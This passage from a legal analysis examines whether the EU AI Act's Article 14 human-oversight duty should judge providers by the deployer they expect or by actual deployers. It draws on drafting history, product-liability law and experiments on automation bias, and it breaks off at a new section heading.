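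The provider's side changed as well. The German version of the proposal, the European Commission's *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), already had "geeignet" in Article 14(3)(b), but did not require measures to be commensurate with the context of use. The measures had to give overseers the five abilities "je nach den Umständen", depending on the circumstances. The final text mentions context in paragraph 3, among the features of the system, and no longer mentions circumstances in paragraph 4, where the overseers appear. Anyone who bases a subjective test on the word "context" has to explain why it now appears alongside risk and autonomy.

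Two changes to Article 9 support the objective test more directly. The proposal referred to the environment in which people were to use the system, and the final text refers to the *presumable* context. The final text also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, a limit the proposal lacked. On the other hand, the legislators lowered one of the demands in Article 14(4). The proposal required that overseers be able to "fully" ("vollständig") understand the system's capacities and limitations, and the final text requires that they be able to "properly" understand the relevant ones. This makes a subjective test somewhat less harsh than it would have been under the 2021 proposal, because a provider can bring an ordinary office manager to a proper understanding more easily than to a full one.

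Drafting history is only supporting evidence in EU law, and a leaked draft carries less weight than an official proposal. The legislators may also have had reasons unrelated to the choice between the two deployers.

Recital 73 fits this history badly. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the law firm's copy of the recital, states that, where appropriate, the provider's oversight measures should "guarantee" that the people assigned to oversight have the necessary competence, training and authority. Taken literally, this makes the provider responsible for whether the office manager at the haulage firm has them. No other passage on human oversight supports the subjective test as strongly.

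However, the recital cannot override the articles, and Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for finding competent overseers. The proposal already dealt with competence in its recitals, so the sentence is probably left over from a stage at which no article covered the subject. "Where appropriate" also leaves room for a narrower meaning. The manufacturer of a surgical robot could lock the console until a surgeon has completed its training course, and requiring this may well be appropriate for such a product. The CV sorter's provider could similarly require a short tutorial before the first log-in. That would give the office manager some of the training she lacks, but it could not give her authority within the firm or more than an afternoon for 400 rejections.

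## The argument for judging by the expected deployer

The main argument for the objective test comes from the way EU product law works, and it does not depend on any single phrase in Article 14. It has four premises:

1. A provider must establish that its system meets the requirements before it sells the system or puts it into service.
2. This one assessment must hold for every buyer.
3. The provider cannot know each buyer when it makes the assessment.
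4. If the same product were lawful for one buyer and unlawful for the next, the CE marking would lose its purpose and providers could not tell whether they were complying with the law.

On this argument, an authority should judge the provider's oversight measures by the deployer the provider should expect, because that is the only deployer the provider can describe when it signs the declaration of conformity.

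The claim about the provider's knowledge is the weakest of the four, because some providers know their buyers very well. But the argument does not fail without it, because a software house that knew all its customers would still be selling them the same product under the same declaration.

### Conformity before the first sale

A CV sorter can breach Article 14 before anyone has bought it. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission states that a system can be high-risk without being in use. The provider has to assess the intended use before the sale, and the system must meet the requirements at that point. Under a purely subjective test, nobody could say then whether the CV sorter conformed, because it would have no actual deployer.

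Annex VI of the Act sets out how the provider of such a tool carries out the assessment, and none of the steps involves visiting a customer. The provider checks its quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. The documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 requires.

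For products under Annex I, the Commission wants to give scrutiny before sale even more weight. Its draft guidelines make high-risk status depend on "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before a product reaches the market, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). A manufacturer's own check, without an outside body, can count as such scrutiny if the manufacturer must apply harmonised standards as part of it.

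The provider's duties continue after the sale, so a favourable assessment is not final. Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life, and Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. However, the provider usually learns from this data about its design or its customers in general. If it finds that reviewers at many small firms accept every rejection, it was wrong about its expected deployer and has to correct the tool for everyone. But the design may still be good if the provider finds that one personnel office is badly run.

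Opponents have a better argument based on the definition of "putting into service". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, the term means supplying a system "for first use directly to the deployer", or for the provider's own use. A provider that delivers straight to a customer must therefore conform when it is dealing with one particular deployer. According to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, a manufacturer also places each unit on the market separately, so every sale has its own date. However, separate dates do not create separate requirements for each unit. The definition also ends with "for its intended purpose", and the provider specifies that purpose.

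Someone who favours the subjective test can accept all this and propose a second check after delivery. The provider would first satisfy the objective test to sell the system, and then be checked again for each workplace. This is coherent, but it leaves the objective test governing the conformity assessment. The second check would also need a legal basis, and the Act's procedures do not contain one for providers.

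### One assessment for every buyer

Some of the Act's provisions make sense only if conformity is a property of a type of system. One example is the transitional rule for older systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this rule applies to a type and model, so an old model does not count as new when it gains a new customer.

Harmonised standards are another reason to judge by the expected deployer. A committee writes a standard long before a particular employer buys a system, and a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity. If suitability depended on each employer's staff, the presumption could fail whenever a customer ran short of recruiters, and providers would have little reason to follow the standard. This benefit is mostly theoretical so far. The European Parliament's research service reported in October 2026 that the European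 standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and that the others were still in development. No standard yet describes the deployer for whom a provider should design its oversight measures.

A single finding can cover workplaces that differ because the finding is conditional. The provider of the CV sorter has to show that a trained recruiter with, say, three minutes for each rejection can catch enough mistakes. That can be true even if the firm that buys the tool has no trained recruiter, just as a ladder can be safe for loads of up to 150 kilograms even if somebody puts 200 kilograms on it.

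A provider could also use conditions to escape the requirement. It could declare its CV sorter suitable on condition that an occupational psychologist spends 20 minutes on every rejection. The claim might be true, but hardly any employer would meet the condition. The argument therefore works only if the law limits providers to conditions that their likely customers can meet. Judging by the expected deployer sets this limit. Without it, a provider could pass the objective test by writing demanding instructions and then sell to anyone.

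Another objection is that providers often adapt business software to each customer. A provider may set a different threshold, connect the tool to the customer's personnel records and train the customer's staff. But a provider needs no new assessment for changes it planned for in the original one, so it can assess several settings in advance, for example for employers with 100, 400 or 2,000 rejections a month, and specify the staff each setting needs. One assessment can therefore cover three expected deployers, and the sales team can match each customer to the right one.

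### The same product, lawful and unlawful

Suppose Finland's authority applies a subjective test and finds the CV sorter's oversight measures unsuitable at a haulage firm in Tampere, while Portugal's authority finds the same measures suitable at a hospital group in Porto. The product would then both conform and fail to conform under one CE marking. A distributor who checked for the marking could not tell from it whether the next sale was lawful. If the Finnish firm hired two recruiters, the provider's breach would end even though the provider had done nothing.

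At the earlier stage of classification, the Commission emphasises uniformity. Its draft guidelines state that classifying an Annex III system has the same effect throughout the Union, subject to national powers in areas such as education. Human involvement also does not change the purpose that makes a system high-risk, so a provider cannot avoid the label by requiring a person to check the results. A high-risk recruitment system remains high-risk whether the employer has excellent recruiters or none. This supports the objective test only by analogy, because staffing matters more to oversight than to classification.

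Legal certainty is a general principle of EU law under which people must be able to work out what the law requires of them, and it matters particularly when the law imposes fines. Article 14 is uncertain under any test, as opponents can fairly point out, because nobody knows exactly how much oversight is "commensurate" with the risks. But a provider can reduce that uncertainty by testing the tool with recruiters and documenting the results, whereas it has no control over a customer's staff rota next year.

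EU law sometimes departs from the idea that a lawful product is lawful for everyone. For example, the rules on pesticides restrict the sale of products meant for professionals to buyers who hold a training certificate. But these rules define the class of buyers in advance, and the seller can ask for the certificate. The product's approval does not depend on how tired or busy a particular farmer is.

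The Medical Devices Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, comes closer to a subjective test in its rules on custom-made devices. A custom-made device, such as a dental crown, is made to a written prescription for one particular patient. A mass-produced device that has to be adapted for a professional user does not qualify. The manufacturer of a custom-made device works to the patient's needs and draws up a statement that identifies the patient, but does not affix a CE marking. The Regulation therefore takes devices tied to one person out of the CE system. The AI Act has no such category, so a system built for a single hospital needs the CE marking like any other.

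The July 2026 Omnibus also shows that legislators can apply different tests to providers and deployers when they want to. A new prohibition, described in William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) and in force from 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaches the rule if it intends the system to produce such images, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. A deployer breaches the rule only if it uses the system to generate them.

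This is in substance the divided reading, which judges the provider by what was foreseeable and the deployer by its actual conduct. It shows that the legislators considered such a division workable within the same Act, but it does not settle how to read Article 14, because they spelled out the difference in the new rule and left Article 14 unchanged.

### Constructing the expected deployer

The objective test would be worthless if a provider could invent its own expected deployer. The best available guidance on preventing this is the Commission's draft on classification. The draft addresses whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. However, the Commission states that the intended purpose matters when assessing compliance with those requirements, so its method for finding the intended purpose is relevant to human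 oversight.

Judging by the published record, the guidelines are not yet final. The Commission released a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them draft guidance. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor whose blog is a weak source for this, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding either, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

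The starting point is the intended purpose, as the provider's own documents and sales material describe it. The Commission expects the description to be clear and to cover every context the provider has in mind. For general systems, it also looks at contracts, terms of service and usage policies. If these materials present a system as suitable for all kinds of uses and do not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, the Commission treats the high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

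The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that, under the draft, a clause in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. The Commission requires the limits to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

The draft applies this method to uses, but it extends easily to kinds of buyer. Suppose the CV sorter's terms of service reserve it for employers with at least three trained recruiters, while the advertisement shows an office manager clearing a stack of applications before lunch. If small print excluding high-risk uses cannot override the marketing, it is hard to see why small print excluding small employers should. An authority should then treat the office manager as part of the expected deployer. To really exclude small employers, the provider would have to change the advertisement, brief its sales staff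 and perhaps ask for the recruiters' names before opening an account.

The intended purpose shows which employers the provider is addressing and what it asks of them, and reasonably foreseeable misuse shows how they are likely to depart from that purpose, for instance by approving rejections in batches. It can also involve buyers the provider did not want. If small firms regularly sign up for a tool reserved for large ones, their use is foreseeable misuse.

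The provider need not guard equally against every kind of misuse, but it cannot ignore the risk. It could disable batch approval or hold back rejections until someone has opened the file. A warning in the contract is a weaker measure. William Fry makes a similar point about the new rule on intimate images, noting that the recitals list usage restrictions as only one of several safeguards and that a provider would struggle to rely on contractual terms alone.

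It remains unclear how weak a deployer the provider has to plan for. Suppose a provider expects 200 customers for a tool that requires three minutes per rejection. Of these customers, 150 can spare four minutes, 40 can spare two and 10 can spare half a minute. The average customer has about 3.4 minutes, which is enough. A provider that planned for the average customer would be following an objective test of a sort, but 50 employers, a quarter of the market, would be unable to oversee the system properly. The law on medical devices and on defective products suggests a better approach.

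### Medical devices designed for their users

Under the Medical Devices Regulation, a device is judged before sale with its intended users in mind. Annex I requires the manufacturer to reduce the risk of errors in use as far as possible, and to consider the environment in which people will use the device and the intended users' technical knowledge, experience, education, training and, where relevant, medical and physical condition. Article 9(5) of the AI Act contains a very similar list, and it also requires providers to consider the deployer they should expect.

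The Regulation also requires manufacturers of devices for lay people to take account of the skills and means available to those users, and of the variation that can reasonably be anticipated in their technique and environment. For example, patients use reusable insulin pens to inject themselves at home. Diabetes can damage eyesight, so a manufacturer that tested its pen only on people with good vision would have misjudged its users. The pen might need larger numbers on the dose dial or an audible click for each unit. But it does not become unlawful because one buyer keeps it in a damp shed, unless people commonly do that.

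A manufacturer must design for the range of users it can anticipate, not just the average one. The 40 employers with two minutes per rejection are a fifth of the CV provider's market and clearly fall within that range. It is more debatable whether the 10 employers with half a minute do. The provider can either make the tool work for them or take effective steps to stop selling it to them. The test remains objective under both options, because an authority can apply it without visiting any of the 200 customers.

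The comparison is closest for the surgical robot, because its manufacturer has to comply with both sets of rules. If Article 14 required the manufacturer to prove that the robot suited each hospital's staff, one part of the assessment would concern the intended surgeon and another the surgeons at a particular hospital. The manufacturer could do the second part only after the first sale. The comparison is weaker for recruitment software. Someone who misreads the dial of an insulin pen usually harms herself, so she has an interest in using it properly. When a recruiter misreads a score, the applicant loses the job and the recruiter suffers nothing. This is a reason to require more of the design, since the user's own caution offers less protection, but it applies to every recruiter and so does not make the test subjective.

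### Product liability and the public at large

Product liability law decides when a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product. Courts apply it after an accident, when the victim is known. Even so, in March 2015 the Court of Justice did not judge the product by the victim's circumstances in *Boston Scientific* (joined cases C-503/13 and C-504/13).

The cases concerned pacemakers and implantable defibrillators sold in Germany. The manufacturer discovered that a component in its pacemakers could degrade and drain the battery without warning, and that a switch in some defibrillators could stick. Surgeons replaced several patients' devices, and health insurers sued to recover costs. Nobody had shown that these particular devices were faulty, but the Court held that such proof was unnecessary. If devices in the same group or production series had a potential defect, a court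 could treat each of them as defective.

The Court measured safety by what the public at large is entitled to expect, taking into account the product's intended purpose, its objective characteristics and the specific requirements of the group of users for whom it is intended. Because patients with pacemakers depend on them and are particularly vulnerable, the required level of safety was especially high. It was the same for every such patient, regardless of the strength of their heart or their distance from a hospital. The test was therefore objective but specific to a group. Similarly, a provider can face stricter requirements when the expected deployer is short of time and training.

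The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, keeps this approach. Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It expressly covers software. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that Union or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the specific needs of the group of users for whom it is intended. Under Recital 30, the analysis should be objective and should not be based on what a particular person is entitled to expect.

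Under the recitals, reasonably foreseeable use also includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer of a surgical robot could not rely on an instruction to remain alert for six hours. By analogy, the provider of the CV sorter should not be able to assume that a reviewer is still alert after 300 files.

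This carries over to the AI Act only in part. Liability law compensates injured people and the AI Act sets conditions for entering the market, so the two could apply different tests without contradiction. The Directive is also limited to death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover pure economic loss or discrimination as such, so an applicant whom the CV sorter wrongly rejects would normally have no claim under it.

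For a patient injured by a surgical robot, however, the two laws are directly connected. Under Article 10 of the Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the harm in question. Article 14 seems likely to count as such a requirement for a surgical robot. If it does, a subjective test would let a patient injured at an understaffed hospital rely on the presumption, because the robot did not conform there, but not a patient injured by the same model at a well-staffed hospital. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but whether the robot was defective would still depend partly on one hospital's staffing, which is hard to reconcile with the objective analysis in Recital 30 of the Directive.

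### Buyers the provider knows

The objective and subjective tests often produce the same result. Let *t* be the time per rejection that a reviewer needs for the oversight measure to give enough protection, *e* the time the expected deployer has, and *a* the time the actual deployer has. The provider passes the objective test if *t* ≤ *e* and the subjective test if *t* ≤ *a*, so the tests disagree only if *t* lies between *a* and *e*. The same reasoning applies to differences in deployers' skill and authority.

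For example, the CV sorter may need three minutes of human review per rejection, and the expected deployer may have three minutes while the haulage firm has only 36 seconds. The provider then passes the objective test but fails the subjective one. If it redesigns the tool so that 30 seconds are enough, it passes both. If it keeps the old design and advertises to firms like the haulage firm, *e* falls to 36 seconds and the provider fails both. The tests therefore disagree least for providers that plan for the customers they pursue.

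If a tool is marketed to small firms, the expected deployer has an office manager and no personnel department. If she has four hours for 400 rejections and needs two minutes for each, she can review 120. The provider must cut the number of files that need review to 120, make each review quicker, or both, and show that applicants are still adequately protected. It cannot argue that a small firm's applicants need less protection. Nor can it use its customers' lack of staff as an excuse, because it knew about that when it chose the market. Under either test, the provider must build something that a busy office manager can use. The tests differ only for a small firm in an unusually bad position, such as one where a driver does the reviews while the office manager is on sick leave.

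Suppose a care-home operator tells the provider, before buying the CV sorter, that two of its three recruiters have left and the third will have one minute for each rejection instead of three. The provider now knows the actual deployer's circumstances, so it cannot plead ignorance. The subjective test requires it to adapt the tool or refuse the sale. The CV sorter still conforms under the objective test, and the only remaining justification for that result is that the product and its assessment are the same for everyone. Most people would probably find this the least attractive result of the objective test.

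The provider's reply matters because the intended purpose includes what the provider specifies in its sales statements. A sales representative who assures the operator that one recruiter is enough may have extended the conditions of use to a single recruiter with a minute per file. The provider would then have to show that the oversight measures work under those conditions. It is in a much better position if it points to the instructions and offers a setting with fewer reviews. Article 14 does not expressly require it to turn the operator away. If the provider receives many similar letters, the expected deployer changes for all its customers.

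One possible compromise is to judge the provider by the actual deployer whenever the provider knew about that deployer's circumstances. This would cover the care-home sale, but it would penalise providers for asking about their customers. A conscientious provider that sent every customer a questionnaire would be responsible for each shortage it discovered, while a competitor that sold subscriptions by credit card would avoid responsibility because it learned nothing about its customers. The objective test avoids this problem because it depends on what the provider should foresee, whether or not it has asked. However, it gives providers little reason to help a customer whose problems are unusual.

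**A system built for one public authority.** A welfare agency commissions a system to assess benefit claims. Its tender specifies 40 caseworkers who each check 30 claims a day, which allows 16 minutes per claim in an eight-hour day. The expected and the actual deployer are the same organisation, and the supplier can visit the office. If the supplier sees there that caseworkers check 60 claims a day, it should expect eight minutes per claim, whatever the tender specifies. The tests give different results only when circumstances change. If the supplier had good reason to rely on 16 minutes and the number of claims doubles two years later, the supplier still passes the objective test but may fail the subjective one.

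The agency may also outsource its casework to a private contractor. The Commission interprets Annex III as covering private companies that act on an authority's behalf, so that a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk rules by marketing its system only to them. A supplier that knows about the outsourcing must therefore count the contractor's staff among the people it expects to oversee the system.

The argument from product regulation is much weaker for older systems in the public sector. According to the Commission's draft, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the provider sold the system before the new rules applied. By then the agency may have used the system for five years, and the supplier may have answered hundreds of calls from its caseworkers. The assessment then comes after the sale, when the supplier knows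 its customer well. If the supplier sold the system to only one agency, the assessment does not have to hold for any other buyer. An authority would have little justification for ignoring the agency's real working conditions in 2030, although it could also take them into account under the objective test by asking what the supplier should expect after five years of experience.

An employer that develops a CV sorter for its own recruitment is both provider and deployer. It must still complete the assessment before first use, because "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use. The employer knows its own staff and does not sell the tool to anyone else, so it would make no sense to judge the tool by a hypothetical employer. If its personnel department has two people and it has no plans to hire more, its documentation could not describe six reviewers, because it could not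 reasonably expect to have them.

On the day of first use, then, *e* and *a* are the same, and so are the results. *e* and *a* can differ later, for instance if one of the two recruiters resigns. The employer, as provider, has still designed a tool that suited the department it could reasonably expect to have, but as deployer it is one overseer short from the day she leaves.

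## The argument for judging by the actual deployer

When one of that employer's two recruiters resigns, the CV sorter stays exactly as it was, but fewer of its mistakes come to light. Supporters of the subjective test start from the applicants who bear the cost. Their argument runs:

1. Human oversight exists to reduce the risks that a system poses to people while it is in use.
2. Whether it reduces them depends on the overseer's workload, training, authority and time, as well as on the system's design.
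3. Workload, training, authority and time differ between deployers that use the same system.
4. A test that ignores these differences can therefore approve oversight that does not work.

Article 14(2) describes the purpose of oversight in almost the same words, and employers obviously differ in how many recruiters they have and how well they train them. The argument still needs evidence that these differences determine whether oversight works.

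The conclusion also isn't enough to justify a subjective test for the provider. The objective test already takes account of any staff shortage that the provider should foresee, so it overlooks only unusual ones. And if oversight fails at one badly run firm, an authority could hold the firm responsible and not the provider. Supporters of a subjective test must also show that the provider should answer for failures that arise from its customers' circumstances, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

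### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues offer the most developed account of when oversight works. They take its main objective to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it. A stop button that does nothing is a "pseudo-option", and so is an override that everyone else ignores.
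- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and carry it through. A severely sleep-deprived person may be unable to, and so may someone whose work is so dull that her mind inevitably wanders.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and gives suitable weight to the other interests involved.

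The office manager at the haulage firm could fail all four conditions. She has a button that reinstates applicants, but it is a pseudo-option if her boss never interviews anyone she reinstates. She cannot learn much about an applicant in 36 seconds. Her concentration will probably fade long before the four-hundredth file, and if her boss has told her to finish by five o'clock, she has a reason to stop looking for mistakes. The hospital group's recruiters use the same button on the same screen and may meet all four conditions.

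Sterz and colleagues add that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. It would therefore be unfair to blame the office manager for most of the mistakes she misses, even though her name is in the log.

They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Calling an overseer simply "effective" means that she is effective enough for the concrete context in which she works. Their examples of context compare types of system, but only five of the sixteen factors they list as helping or hindering oversight are features of the technical design, such as options to intervene and a preselection of cases for review. The other eleven concern the overseer or her surroundings, including training, exhaustion, time pressure and the design of her job.

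Several of these depend on specific arrangements at the deployer. A personnel manager who must both fill the interview slots with the best candidates and watch for unfairness has a conflict of roles. An employer that asks for a written report on each override may make its overseers more careful or teach them to stop overriding. Significant time pressure makes a case harder to understand, and it also removes causal power if the option to override is available only for a moment.

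In Sterz and colleagues' overview, none of the five design features contributes to self-control or fitting intentions. The list is only illustrative, and a provider can help indirectly, for instance by shortening the queue so that the reviewer is less tired. But on this account, a provider could perfect its interface and still leave these two of the four conditions largely to its customers. Sterz and colleagues suggest that the list could guide assessments of oversight measures under Article 14. An authority that worked through all sixteen entries would soon be asking about a particular workplace, as the subjective test requires.

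### Recruiters and bankers with a biased assistant

The largest experiment on the kind of decision a CV sorter supports comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal characteristics who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models left both characteristics out.

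In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals from the two countries each chose whom to hire or lend to in 12 pairs of applicants. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told participants whether their model took account of gender and nationality, and warned those using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. Participants could reject the model's recommendation, and earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well.

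Without AI, the professionals favoured women over comparable men. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model. When they used the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italian applicants. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals' weak reliance on the models was still evidently enough to change which applicants were disadvantaged.

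This is good evidence that an override, an explanation and a warning do not guarantee effective oversight, but much weaker evidence for the subjective test. Participants all did the same kind of online task, and the researchers did not vary workload, time, training or authority, so the study could not show that a well-staffed employer would have done better than a badly staffed one. The stakes were also low, since participants earned about €5 on average and no applicant's career depended on their decisions. The result also slightly supports the objective test. If ordinary professionals fail to neutralise a biased model in a standard setting, an authority can find the oversight measures unsuitable by considering the expected deployer, without inspecting any actual one.

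Follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment bear more directly on differences between deployers. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for more guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The longer report on the project, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), concludes that overseers often go along with a biased system when the bias suits the organisation's norms and objectives. If so, the same product could be safe at an employer that rewards dissent and unsafe at one that punishes it. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how large this effect is, but no provider can see a deployer's norms from outside.

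The report recommends monitoring outcomes after people have intervened, as well as testing the AI beforehand. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's short account of the same work, adds that organisations should foster a culture that puts fairness first and train people to manage AI tools. Outcomes after human intervention occur only at actual deployers, so the advice to monitor them fits the subjective test better. A provider could still pool the results from many customers and use them to correct its idea of the expected deployer.

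### Pathologists against the clock

Of the causes of failure, time pressure most obviously separates the haulage firm from the hospital group. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) varied it in an experiment with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked without AI, then estimated the same images two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round they did half the images under a time limit.

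The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but it also misled some experts who had been right. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that in 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, an expert followed the AI and moved an earlier estimate across a threshold of 25% tumour cells. The AI corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases. In the other 38, about 7% of the 560, the expert had been right the first time.

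Reversals of this kind were no more frequent under time pressure, but they seem to have led to larger errors, as the average error that the researchers associate with the bias rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues also found that the experts gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure, and that those with more professional experience depended on it less. Both results support the claim that a deployer's circumstances matter, because deployers differ in how much time and experience their staff have.

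But the results are too limited for an authority to apply as a formula. The participants were few, came from one medical specialty, and all did the same diagnostic task online. The difference in error size is a descriptive comparison based on a small number of reversals. Across all the estimates, the effect of time pressure on accuracy was not statistically significant. Experience was not randomly assigned, so experienced pathologists may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Some of the 38 reversals could also have happened without the machine's influence, because people sometimes judge the same image differently on two days.

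Earlier research on time pressure is mixed too. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people short of time relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), also on pathologists working with AI, time pressure weakened confirmation bias, the tendency to accept advice because it agrees with what one already thinks. The researchers suspect that automation bias took its place, as hurried pathologists accepted predictions whether or not they agreed with them. So a shortage of time may change the kind of mistake people make as well as the number. Clearly, 36 seconds is too little for an untrained reviewer, but the research gives an authority very little help in deciding between two minutes and three.

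The evidence on practice and training is also mixed. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine by the researchers who ran it, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The same article mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected bad algorithmic advice, and drivers who took over in time from autonomous cars. Sterz and colleagues think that training can help if it confronts people with the system's errors, but note that the benefits found so far are inconsistent. The office manager would not become a competent overseer just by using the CV sorter for a year.

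*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which oversight fails. Some overseers have too little time, training or authority to make a difference. Others have enough of all three and still do not detect the system's errors. A subjective test that checked only staffing and training would catch the first problem but not the second. To follow the argument from effectiveness, an authority would have to look at results. Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief on the proposed Act that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

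None of these experiments followed one AI system through several organisations with different levels of staffing, which is the comparison needed to support the subjective test. Together, they make it likely that circumstances affect oversight, but they do not show how much of the difference between two deployers an authority could attribute to those circumstances.

### Why a warning is not enough

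Laux and Ruschemeier connect this research to the wording of Article 14. Psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention. Besides design, workload and training, the causes they have proposed include tiredness, conscientiousness, task complexity and whether the user is accountable for the outcome. Most of these are outside the provider's control. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute the mismatch between the provider's duty and the causes of the bias to EU product safety law's focus on whoever supplies the product.

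One way to remove the mismatch would be to read the duty narrowly. The provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and on this reading a paragraph about it in the instructions would be enough. If the office manager skipped that paragraph, or read it and was too tired to act on it, the haulage firm would be responsible. The wording arguably permits this reading, and complying with it would cost providers almost nothing.

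Laux and Ruschemeier reject it because Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective. They argue that this requirement loses its meaning if nobody checks whether a warning made anyone more aware. They also see little value in awareness for its own sake, since its purpose is to make the bias less frequent, and they think the provider should have to take measures that achieve this. Such measures might resemble proposals for reducing racial and gender bias in American courts. Besides reminding decision-makers of their own fallibility, these include slowing the pace, simplifying tasks and keeping a record of decisions that could reveal a pattern. The CV sorter's provider could limit how many rejections a reviewer sees in an hour.

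How far this supports the subjective test depends on whose awareness the authority measures. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the view that the provider has no responsibility for whether overseers are *actually* aware of the bias, and they suggest that its occurrence could be evidence of a breach. Both points seem to concern the real people at a real deployer. (Proving that the bias influenced any particular decision is difficult, which matters for enforcement.)

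But an authority could reject the narrow reading and still apply an objective test. Suppose the provider recruits 100 people who resemble its likely users and gives half of them the tool with the warning and half the tool without it. The provider plants some obviously wrong rejections and counts how many each group accepts. If the warning makes no difference, it is ineffective for the expected deployer, and the provider has to find a better measure before it sells the tool. The authority would not need to know anything about the haulage firm. It could therefore require more than a bare warning without requiring a guarantee for each workplace.

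Laux and Ruschemeier do not argue for a guarantee. They accept that the provider cannot control every cause of the bias, and argue that deployers should also have to raise awareness of it where deployers control the causes. They want harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the measures keep up with the evidence. Their position is closer to the divided reading than to a subjective test for the provider.

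### Who answers for the workplace

A defender of the objective test can accept all of the evidence, which shows that some causes of failure lie in the workplace. The office manager needs training and more time than an afternoon. Her employer can give her both and has a duty to do so under Article 26(2), whereas the provider cannot change anyone's working hours. If an authority also found the provider in breach, it would add a second responsible party that could not directly fix the problem. On this view, the argument from effectiveness is sound, but it supports holding the deployer responsible.

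Corrêa and colleagues offer a reply for supporters of the subjective test. The provider chooses the oversight measures without full information about how a deployer will use the system, while the deployer has that information but mostly carries out what the provider chose. As Corrêa and colleagues read the Act, it does not require the two to cooperate before the first use. The provider can learn from its customers later through its monitoring after sale, but by then the system will already have been used on some people.

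The reply is strongest where the measure fails even though the deployer has good staff. Suppose a shipping company has its experienced crew managers review rejections on board, over a slow satellite link. The panel that explains each score takes 40 seconds to load, so the managers stop opening it. More training would not help. The company could move the reviews ashore or stop using the tool, but only the provider can produce a lighter panel. If the provider could not have foreseen reviews at sea, it has a duty to produce that panel under the subjective test but not under the objective test.

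Such cases are probably rare, though, and there is a milder remedy for them. Corrêa and colleagues think that providers and deployers should work out suitable measures together before the system is first used, even though the Act does not expressly require it. The provider would then learn about the satellite link and could adapt the panel, without a finding that the same product conforms on land but not at sea.

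A supporter could also narrow the missing premise and hold the provider responsible only for failures it could have prevented. This would excuse the provider when a deployer's overseers are malicious, but it does not draw a clear line in ordinary cases. A provider can make up for many shortages of staff or training by design, for instance with a shorter queue or a compulsory tutorial. For almost any understaffed deployer, it would then be debatable whether one more change to the product would have been enough.

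### Refused buyers and overbuilt products

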